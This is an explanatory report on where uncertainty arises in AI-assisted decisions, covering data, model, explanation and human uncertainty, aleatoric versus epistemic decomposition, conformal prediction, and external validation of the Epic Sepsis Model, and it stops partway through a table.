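# Sources of uncertainty when people decide with the help of AI: data, model, explanation and human

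## Four sources of uncertainty in one decision

Doctors, judges, loan officers and admissions staff now often make decisions with the help of a computer prediction, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate, a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. The prediction usually comes from a machine-learning model, a program that learns a rule from past cases and applies it to a new one. Sometimes a second program explains which facts raised or lowered the prediction. The field that develops such programs is called explainable AI, or XAI. The person still makes the decision. The prediction, the explanation and the person's own judgement can each be unreliable. Researchers study where uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions comes from and how it passes from one step to the next.

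In this invented example, a doctor on a hospital ward sees a 70-year-old man with a fever. He may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment, but the treatment can harm him if he does not have it. Software estimates his sepsis risk at 30% and lists the main reasons for the score: a fast heart rate, a high white-cell count and his age. Nobody has yet measured his lactate, a blood value that helps doctors recognise severe sepsis, so the software has filled the gap with a typical value. The doctor has to decide whether to treat him.

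*Data uncertainty* comes from missing, noisy, outdated, mislabelled or unrepresentative data, either in the training records or in the patient's own record. Here, the man's lactate value is a guess, and his heart rate may come from a loose sensor. *Model uncertainty* comes from the model's form, assumptions and training, including too few training examples. If only a dozen men with his mix of illnesses appeared in the training records, the 30% estimate is based on very little data, and another type of model might have estimated 15%.

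The list of reasons introduces *explanation uncertainty* (also called "XAI method uncertainty"), which is doubt about whether an explanation is stable and true to the model. If the explanation program ran again, age might move from third place to first even though nothing about the patient had changed. The last source is *human uncertainty*, which includes the decision-maker's doubt about the case, the AI or their own judgement, as well as variation between people and within one person. A colleague might treat this man at once, and the same doctor might choose differently at the end of a night shift.

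### Other terms

Several terms describe how far to believe the number on the screen. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, so of every 100 patients to whom a calibrated score gives 30%, about 30 develop sepsis. Calibration is a property of groups, and *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that good calibration does not show how uncertain the estimate for one patient is. *External validation* means testing a model on people or places not used to build it, as when a hospital in Rome tries a score from Leuven on its own past patients. An *ensemble* is several models trained for the same task, whose agreement or disagreement serves as information. If ten sepsis models give the man risks ranging from 5% to 70%, the doctor has reason to distrust each of them. *Predictive multiplicity*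 is the existence of equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person. Two hospitals might buy equally good scores and find that one gives this man a 30% risk and the other 8%.

On the explanation side, a *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, for instance ten of the thirty percentage points to the heart rate. *SHAP* and *LIME* are two common methods. Both run a trained model on altered inputs, for example with the man's heart rate changed, and record how the score changes. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. A list that puts the white-cell count near the top when the model barely used it is unfaithful.

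*Reliance* is the degree to which a person follows the AI's advice, and *overreliance* is following it when it is wrong. A doctor who sends a septic patient home because the screen showed a 3% risk has overrelied on the AI.

### Where the four-way division comes from

Förster, Hagn and colleagues, who are information-systems researchers, proposed this division in *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (2025) while looking for a common scheme for explanations that also convey uncertainty. They planned five rounds of work and published after three. They first drafted a scheme from their own discussions, then searched the literature and found 143 relevant papers, and then revised the draft. They described the result as preliminary, and had yet to hold interviews and focus groups with 12 outside experts.

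The scheme follows the steps of a decision. Data go into a model, an explanation method works on the model's output, and a person reads the result. The four sources are therefore places where uncertainty arises, and each can hold several kinds. The scheme also subdivides the sources, for example by separating systematic bias in a model from random variance, a distinction that is important later in this report.

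A year later, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, set the four sources in advance and reviewed the research on each. They searched two digital libraries and twelve leading journals and conferences, using one set of search terms for each source of uncertainty and a fifth, general set built on the word "uncertain". Every set also required a term for explainable AI.

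| Search set | Papers found |
|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | 241 |
| Model uncertainty | 196 |
| Explanation uncertainty | 60 |
| Human uncertainty | 145 |
| Uncertainty in general | 281 |
| Total | 923 |

Screening titles and abstracts left 144 papers, and screening full texts left 52. Following citations backwards and forwards added 40, for a total of 92. Eight annotators labelled each paper by the sources of uncertainty it covered, and a paper could have more than one label. On a 20% sample, pairs of annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.814 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect).

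Their main finding is that researchers have mostly studied the four sources in isolation, with very little cross-referencing. The labelling did not force this result, because a paper could carry several labels, but the search affected the results in other ways. It found the 60 papers on explanations using only two word stems, "fidel" and "faithful", so it could miss a study of unstable explanations that used neither. It would also miss work on how much doctors disagree with each other unless that work mentioned explainable AI. Because the search started from four sources, it was unlikely to find a fifth.

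A possible fifth source is the researcher who builds the model. Barreñada and colleagues treat this as a source of uncertainty that affects all the others, since modellers differ in skill, habits and preferred methods. The people who label the training records also belong to more than one category. If two specialists disagree about whether a past patient had sepsis, their human uncertainty becomes data uncertainty in the training set.

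*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adjust to their users, also gives some support to the view that human uncertainty has received less attention than the other sources. Only 10 of the 50 works it covers model the user's uncertainty, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or past reliance.

Studying each source of uncertainty in isolation is a problem because uncertainty in one can carry over to the others. Suppose the man's combination of values lies far outside anything in the training records. The model's 30% is then a guess, and a perfectly faithful explanation will accurately show how the model reached it. Förster and colleagues' 2026 review points out that attributions can match the model's internal logic and still mislead about the real phenomenon. A researcher who tested only faithfulness would miss this problem.

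### Which doubts more data can remove

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in outcomes that remains however many examples of the same kind one collects. For instance, one of two patients with identical records may develop sepsis while the other does not. *Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt from lack of knowledge, which more examples or a better model could reduce, such as doubt about a rare condition that appears only a few times in the model's training data. The distinction matters to the doctor because it bears on whether there is anything to do about the doubt.

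It would be convenient if data uncertainty were simply aleatoric and model uncertainty simply epistemic, and some authors do use the words that way. The sepsis case shows why this fails. Someone might call each of three difficulties a "data problem": the missing lactate, the shortage of similar patients in the training records, and the plain unpredictability of who becomes septic. They have different remedies, and the last may have none. (In the terms used here, the shortage of similar patients counts as model uncertainty, because it concerns what the model could learn.)

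The remedy for the missing lactate value is a blood test. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents a sepsis tool that draws many plausible values for the absent measurements, takes the spread of the resulting risk scores as its uncertainty, and recommends the laboratory test that should shrink the spread most. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) uses a similar method. The study hid values in patients' records and filled them in 100 times each, which gave every patient a range of risk scores. Most patients needed half of the measurements or fewer to reach a prediction equivalent to the one from the full record, on the favourable assumption that the most informative measurements arrive first. Even the prediction from the full record can be wrong if the model is bad.

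Reducing the doubt caused by the shortage of patients like this man takes more training records, not more blood tests on him, and even more records remove only part of it. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much, using the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. They set aside 100 real patients and trained models to estimate those patients' risk, using three training-set sizes. For each size, they trained 594 versions of the model on 100 random samples each, which made 59,400 models. The versions differed in modelling method, in how the measurements were defined and handled, and in which of three hospitals supplied the patients. The researchers generated synthetic patients from real records to get training sets as large as 10,000.

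| What varied between models | Training patients | Average spread of one patient's risk estimates (0 to 1) | Average share of models on the minority side of the 10% surgery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Only the random sample | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurement and hospital | 400 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Sample, method, measurement and hospital | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

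The spread covers the middle 95% of models. Using 25 times as many patients nearly eliminated the uncertainty from sampling but barely reduced the rest. The models' average ability to rank patients by risk stayed at about 0.92 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the problem did not show up in the usual performance measure. Malignancy was common in this group (37%), which widens the spread compared with rarer conditions. However, the researchers could vary only what their existing records allowed, and they think the true uncertainty is probably larger.

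Whether the unpredictability of who becomes septic can be reduced depends on what the hospital measures. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the roll of a die, which is pure chance to someone who records nothing about the throw but would be predictable to someone who could measure every position and rotation. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are distinct only relative to a given model and given data. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, turn this into a procedure. When a prediction is too uncertain, their algorithm compares the estimates of the two kinds. If the epistemic estimate is larger, it acquires more labelled patients, and if the aleatoric estimate is larger, it acquires another kind of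 measurement on the same patient, moving from the medical record to laboratory tests to cultures.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge, remains no matter how much more data is collected from the same source. A single observation from a different source can remove it. As a rough illustration, if a sepsis score is trained only on adults, data from another million adults may reveal nothing about a feature of the illness that appears only in children. Advice to collect more data is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which data.

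### Random variation and systematic error

Random variation and systematic error need different checks. Retraining a model on another sample of patients, or from another random starting point, will change its estimate for the man a little. This is random variation, and an ensemble can show some of it. Systematic error pushes the estimates in the same direction every time, so models that share the error agree with one another. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, stress that this distinction is separate from the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small sample and a wrong model form both cause epistemic uncertainty, but a larger sample fixes only the first. The error from a wrong form persists even with unlimited data, until someone corrects the assumption.

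Wrong labels can cause errors that are hard to detect. Gruber and colleagues show that when some recorded outcomes are false, a model learns the true probability plus the probability of a false positive label, minus the probability of a false negative one. In an invented example, the people who reviewed past records mislabelled 10% of septic patients as healthy and 10% of healthy patients as septic, and the true risk for patients like this man is 5%. False positives add 9.5 points and false negatives subtract 0.5, so the model learns a risk of 14%, almost three times too high. Equal error rates cancel out only when the true risk is exactly 50%. More records with the same labelling errors will only reduce the model's uncertainty around 14%, and an ensemble trained on them will cluster around the same figure. The score will also pass a calibration check against those labels, because 14% of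 such patients are recorded as having sepsis.

Models can also make systematic errors when the labels are good. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of ten neural networks on an artificial problem with a known answer. In one region the true curve was intricate and the noise close to zero. Standard limits on complexity during training made the networks miss the curve there in much the same way. Their disagreement stayed low, which an observer would read as confidence, and the ensemble's estimate of noise rose because it included their shared error. A doctor shown those two figures would conclude that the case was inherently unpredictable, when in fact the model was wrong.

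The ensemble also understated the random part. Its ten networks shared one dataset and differed only in their random starts and similar details of training, so their spread left out the variation that a different set of examples would have caused. When the researchers drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, the estimates varied more than the ensemble had indicated. They recommend treating an ensemble's spread as a lower bound, and checking for bias separately on held-out data or with expert knowledge. Held-out data will not expose the error in the label example if its records have the same false labels.

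*Can we trust our models?* (2026) is partly a reply to Jiménez and colleagues. It includes a theorem to the same effect, that a well-calibrated spread cannot carry information about bias, but argues that such estimates remain trustworthy locally when they meet a calibration condition. That seems a reasonable defence of the spread as a measure of scatter. The doctor still needs another way to find out whether all the models are wrong together.

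Researchers study each source of uncertainty in different ways. Tests on new records, especially records from other hospitals and with better labels, are the main way to detect data uncertainty and systematic error. Retraining experiments measure model uncertainty by showing how much predictions vary from one trained model to the next, and repeated runs of SHAP or LIME show how much explanations vary. Studies measure human uncertainty directly by giving the same case to several experts, or to one expert twice. Laboratory and field experiments record what people do with an AI's advice, while surveys record only what they say they want. Propagation studies alter the data or the model and track the effect on the explanation, which shows how uncertainty passes between sources.

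## Theory: separating noise in the world from gaps in the model's knowledge

The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful to a doctor only if someone can calculate how much of each a patient's score contains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put both at 50%. They could look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

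A single probability does not distinguish noise in the world from gaps in the model's knowledge. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the average chance of heads is 50%, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Most methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore keep a set of plausible models and compare their predictions for the same case. There are two standard calculations, one for quantities and one for categories.

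### Splitting the variance

For a quantity such as days in hospital, each model predicts a mean and a variance (the average squared distance of outcomes from that mean). Suppose five models predict that a patient will stay 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days, each with a variance of 4. The average prediction is 6 days.

For any one model, the average squared outcome equals its variance plus its squared mean. Averaging this over the five models gives 4 + 38 = 42. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, 36, gives a total variance of 6, which falls into two parts:

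*total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means*

Here that is 4 + 2. The 4 is the aleatoric estimate, because that much scatter would remain even if one of the models were exactly right. The 2 is the epistemic estimate, which would be zero if the models all predicted the same mean.

### Splitting the entropy

For a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability p it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. The calculation has three steps:

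1. Average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each model's own probability and average those. This is the aleatoric estimate.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The remainder, called mutual information, is the epistemic estimate.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains conditional entropy as the uncertainty that would remain if the right model were known. Mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right.

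Two invented patients show the difference. Five models estimate the sepsis risk of each.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |

A screen that showed only the average would show 50% for both. That would be enough if the doctor had to choose on the spot, since the average is the best available guess in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often make this argument against the distinction, but reply that people can often postpone or refuse a decision, or act to reduce the uncertainty first.

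For patient A, the models all give the same answer, so working out which one is right would not help. The doctor could instead measure something the models did not have, such as lactate, or weigh the harm of needless treatment against the harm of missing sepsis. For patient B, the doctor would benefit from finding out which model to believe, for example by asking a specialist who has seen many such patients or using a model trained on more of them.

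Suppose one of the five models is right, each is equally likely to be that one, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A doctor who acts on the models' average prediction will be wrong for 50 of every 100 patients like B. A doctor who knew the right model would be wrong for 10, 30, 50, 30 or 10, depending on the model, for an average of 26. (The match with 0.26 bits is a coincidence.) For patients like A, both doctors would be wrong for 50 of every 100.

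De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give a similar rule for image recognition. Their rule is to ask a human if a photograph clearly shows an unfamiliar object, and to take another photograph if something blocks the view of the object.

### Where the set of models comes from

Both formulas work for any set of models, so the results depend on how researchers obtain the set. In the Bayesian approach, they give every candidate model a starting weight, then adjust it according to how well the model fits the training records. For large neural networks, doing this exactly takes too much computation, and the usual approximations often cover only models close to one good solution, as Jiménez and colleagues point out.

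Ensembles are simpler. Researchers train several networks on the same records from different random starting points; de Jong and colleagues trained ten. Dropout takes even less computation, because it needs only one network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the patient's record through, and repeats this with a new selection each time. Each pass counts as a separate model, and de Jong and colleagues used 50. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals, applies the variance formula to these passes.

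Agreement between ensemble members can be misleading. Young shows this with an artificial problem, restated here in medical terms. A hidden factor sets a patient's risk at either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. All the training records come from a ward where the factor has no effect, so they contain no information about it. The best single answer is then 50%, and training moves every network towards it. In Young's experiment, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits.

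The doctor would see every model at 50%, as with patient A, and conclude that the outcome was a matter of chance. But a few observations from a ward where the factor matters would move the estimate close to 10% or 90%.

This result applies when training drives every network to the same best answer, as with models trained across many simulated problems. Most ensembles, however, learn from a single dataset. For a simple linear version of that case, Young proves that the networks' disagreement depends on the size of their random starting weights, which the developer chooses. The disagreement equals the true uncertainty only if that size happens to be right. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that the differences between sub-ensembles shrank as the sub-ensembles grew, and that single wide networks showed a similar pattern. A large model may therefore appear to have little epistemic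 uncertainty because it is large.

### What the split leaves out

The usual methods estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, and assume that the chosen type of model can represent the true relationship. Hüllermeier and Waegeman see no practical way to measure the risk that this assumption is wrong, because that would require comparing every type of model that someone might have chosen.

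The shared error in Jiménez and colleagues' artificial problem ended up in the noise estimate because a network learns its variance from the size of its own errors. The learned variance is the true noise variance plus the square of the systematic error. Suppose certain patients stay 6 days on average, with a variance of 4, and all five models wrongly predict 9 days. The learned variance will be 4 + 3², or 13, and the models' disagreement will be zero. A better type of model would remove the 9 points that come from the wrong prediction.

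*DEUP* (2021) proposes training a second model to predict the first one's errors on records it has not seen. This can detect a systematic error, but someone has to build and maintain the second model.

The split also depends on which variables the hospital recorded, as the die example showed. Suppose half of the patients with patient A's record have high lactate and a 90% risk, while the other half have low lactate and a 10% risk. A model without lactate will correctly give them all a 50% risk, and its uncertainty of 1 bit will be entirely aleatoric. Adding lactate cuts the aleatoric part to 0.47 bits. It also halves the number of past patients who match any new one, so the model's estimates become less certain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that, in general, new variables tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

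Gruber and colleagues connect this dependence to an older disagreement in statistics about whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, since what counts as knowledge determines which uncertainty more information can reduce.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids having to choose a good set of models. It turns any model's output into a range, or a list of possible outcomes, that contains the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

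In the simplest version, a hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose data were not used to train the model. The model predicts each one's length of stay, and the hospital sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 3 days. As long as the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, but a poor model will give wider ranges.

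The guarantee is an average over patients, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) contrasts it with *conditional coverage*, a much stronger property that would hold for each set of patient characteristics. Suppose the ranges contain the truth for 95% of 900 common cases but only 45% of 100 rare ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, which meets the guarantee, even though more than half of the rare cases have a wrong range. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) warns of such pockets of poor coverage.

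A patient would prefer the individual guarantee, but exact individual guarantees are known to be impossible without assumptions about the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues look for weaker versions that are achievable in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). With measurements on a continuous scale, hardly any two patients have the same record, so past errors alone cannot establish the error rate for one exact record. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), a method that met the individual guarantee would have to give ranges too wide to be useful. Researchers have therefore turned to partial versions, such as approximate guarantees for each class of outcome.

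Even the average guarantee fails if new patients differ from old ones. For example, if the hospital starts to admit older patients or changes how it measures white cells, a new patient's error is no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 100 places.

Conformal prediction also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A version that works from the average probability would treat patients A and B identically, and might list both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" for each. The doctor would know how often such lists include the correct answer, but couldn't use them to choose between a blood test and a second opinion. Jiménez and colleagues therefore see conformal prediction as a complement to epistemic estimates, not a replacement.

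### The dispute over separating the two parts

The strongest early evidence against the decompositions came from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produced a set of predictions that could be decomposed into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For each of these, the paper compared how the two estimates ranked the images. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so using both estimates adds little to using one.

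Some of the overlap between the two kinds of uncertainty is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimates from unrelated methods, one based on an image's distance from the training images and the other on an ordinary network's own uncertainty. They suggested estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

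De Jong and colleagues replied that correlation is the wrong test, because accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must be correlated if noisy cases also tend to be unfamiliar. They changed one kind of uncertainty at a time and checked whether the estimate of the other stayed the same. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels should change only the aleatoric one, except at the extremes.

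The entropy method estimated epistemic uncertainty fairly well, but its aleatoric estimate usually rose with more data when it should have stayed flat. A variance method adapted to categories did worse, since shuffled labels raised both of its estimates. On ImageNet, an ensemble with the entropy method gave an epistemic estimate that passed both checks, but its aleatoric estimate still changed when it should not have, so this result supports only the epistemic half of the split.

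The entropy method also limits total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome to 1 bit. If the aleatoric estimate is 1 bit, the epistemic estimate must be zero, however little the models have learned.

Neither study could compare the estimates with the true amounts of uncertainty for each case. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), also including Mucsányi, did this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known rules with known noise, so they could calculate the true amounts and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods on 312 tasks.

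| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Estimated and true aleatoric uncertainty | 0.42 to 0.86, depending on the method |
| Estimated and true epistemic uncertainty | 0.16 to 0.69, depending on the method |
| True aleatoric and true epistemic uncertainty (measured as the spread of plausible rules) | 0.42 |
| The two estimates from an ensemble of networks | 0.36 |
| The two estimates from the most entangled method | 1.00 |

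The ensemble's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty overlapped no more than the true quantities did. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the entanglement is less severe than earlier work reported, at least when epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible rules. However, low overlap did not make a method accurate, and the methods ranked differently on overlap than on accuracy. Every method tracked the spread better than the full epistemic error, which includes systematic mistakes. A neural network using the DEUP approach, which should catch such mistakes, was among the two worst. The benchmark covers only artificial numerical outcomes, so it does not overturn the ImageNet results for categories.

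Other critics object to the definitions. The ICLR blogpost *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other, and Young proves one such conflict. In the hidden-factor example without noise, the entropy formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet more records from the same ward would never remove it. This conflicts with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young argues that even if most researchers mean "removable in principle, by some data", software often relies on the stricter meaning, for example when it responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same records.

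*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) tries to separate the two better by training each estimate in its own part of the model. The epistemic part is trained to estimate prediction error, and the aleatoric part to estimate lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without loss of accuracy. The approach suits tasks where several people can label the same text or image. It is harder to apply to sepsis, because each patient's outcome can be observed only once.

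*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves bounds on how far a predictor's estimates can be from the truth if the predictor meets a stronger version of calibration. *Can we trust our models?* describes a related check that uses ordinary outcomes. The check groups cases that received the same spread of predictions and compares their average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. For patients like B, whose estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9, the spread passes if about half turn out to be septic. Few patients share exactly the same spread, so the test has to group similar ones.

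On this evidence, a method can give the two estimates somewhat separate meanings, but their sizes are doubtful. Wizgall and colleagues scored only whether methods ranked cases correctly, so a high score would not show that patient B's 0.26 bits was the right amount.

### From the estimates to a decision

The value of separating the two also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that missing sepsis is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then better at any risk above 1 in 11, or about 9%. All five estimates for patient B are higher, so the doctor should treat the patient whichever model is right, and the 0.26 bits of disagreement do not affect the decision. When the two errors were equally bad, the same disagreement accounted for 24 wrong decisions per 100 patients. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) argues more generally that no single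 measure of uncertainty suits every task and that the measure should weigh errors as the decision does.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly found that two common tests of epistemic estimates, flagging unfamiliar cases and choosing which new records to collect, favor different methods. It also proves that the best score for deciding when to withhold a prediction is a weighted mixture of true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with weights that depend on the goal. A hospital that wants few errors overall should refer patients with high total uncertainty. If it wants to avoid only the errors that a better model would not have made, it should refer those with high epistemic uncertainty.

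Testing epistemic estimates on a single task can mislead. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the estimates to pick out red ones. When they used all the red wines, which are chemically far from the white, the ranking of methods closely matched the ranking on their main benchmark. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings largely stopped matching. Ensembles did best, and the two methods that led the main benchmark did little better than chance. Likewise, a sepsis model trained on adults might flag children as unfamiliar but miss an adult with an unusual combination of ordinary values.

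Theory can therefore show what follows from a given set of models, costs and assumptions, and it can rule out some guarantees, such as an assumption-free one for each patient. Retraining experiments are needed to measure how far equally accurate models differ about real patients, and laboratory experiments are needed to test whether doctors act differently when they see the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The advice to ask a human when epistemic uncertainty is high also assumes that the human knows something about the patient that the models don't capture. If five specialists would give patient B the same range of estimates as the five models, referring the patient to one of them only replaces the average with one opinion from that range.

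## Validation on new records: how poor data misleads a model

Every estimate of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty depends on the hospital's records. If the records are wrong, the estimates are wrong too, and the screen usually doesn't show it. Validation on new records can reveal that data have misled a model, but data can be wrong in several ways, most of which can affect both the training records and the record of the patient the doctor is treating.

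| Defect | Effect in training | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Doctors mostly order lactate when they already suspect sepsis, so the model learns that a gap means a healthier patient | The gap may only mean that the laboratory is slow |
| Measurement error | Noisy readings make a useful warning sign look weaker than it is | A loose sensor moves this patient's score |
| Wrong or proxy labels | The model learns to predict a stand-in for the illness, such as a billing code | Patients whom doctors tend to overlook get low scores |
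| Outdated records | The model learns patterns from old tests and treatments | The score no longer fits current practice |
| Changed population | The model learns from too few patients of the kind it will meet later | The same score means a different risk |

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Several of these defects probably affected the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It combines about 50 variables into a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* lists laboratory results, vital signs, past visits and medication orders among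 the variables.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had not supplied any of the training records. They used the scores that the software had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%).

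Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 and also found poor calibration.

Michigan's nurses and doctors received an alert when a score reached 6. Counted by hospitalization, the alerts sorted patients as follows.

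| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognized many of those cases. The model flagged 183 septic patients who did not get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

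### What counted as sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the labels. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so anyone building or testing a model has to choose a rule for identifying it in the records. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

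A model trained on Epic's labels learns to predict sepsis that doctors recognized, at about the time they recognized it. Because its inputs include medication orders, an order for antibiotics can raise a patient's score just after the doctor has decided to treat, which makes the alert correct but useless. This is called *label leakage* because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

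Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They tested the same model on the same patients and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
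| Scores before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 85% of the septic hospitalizations, at least one came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Once the researchers removed the scores that followed such an order, the model did no better than guessing. Records are also thinner early in a stay, which may explain some of the drop in performance. Still, the period before treatment is when a warning could change what the doctor does.

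The choice of definition also matters for the newer version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. No clinician saw the scores, so the alerts could not influence anyone's behaviour. They scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual one in research, SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reporting, and the CDC uses the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance.

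| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged encounters that had sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

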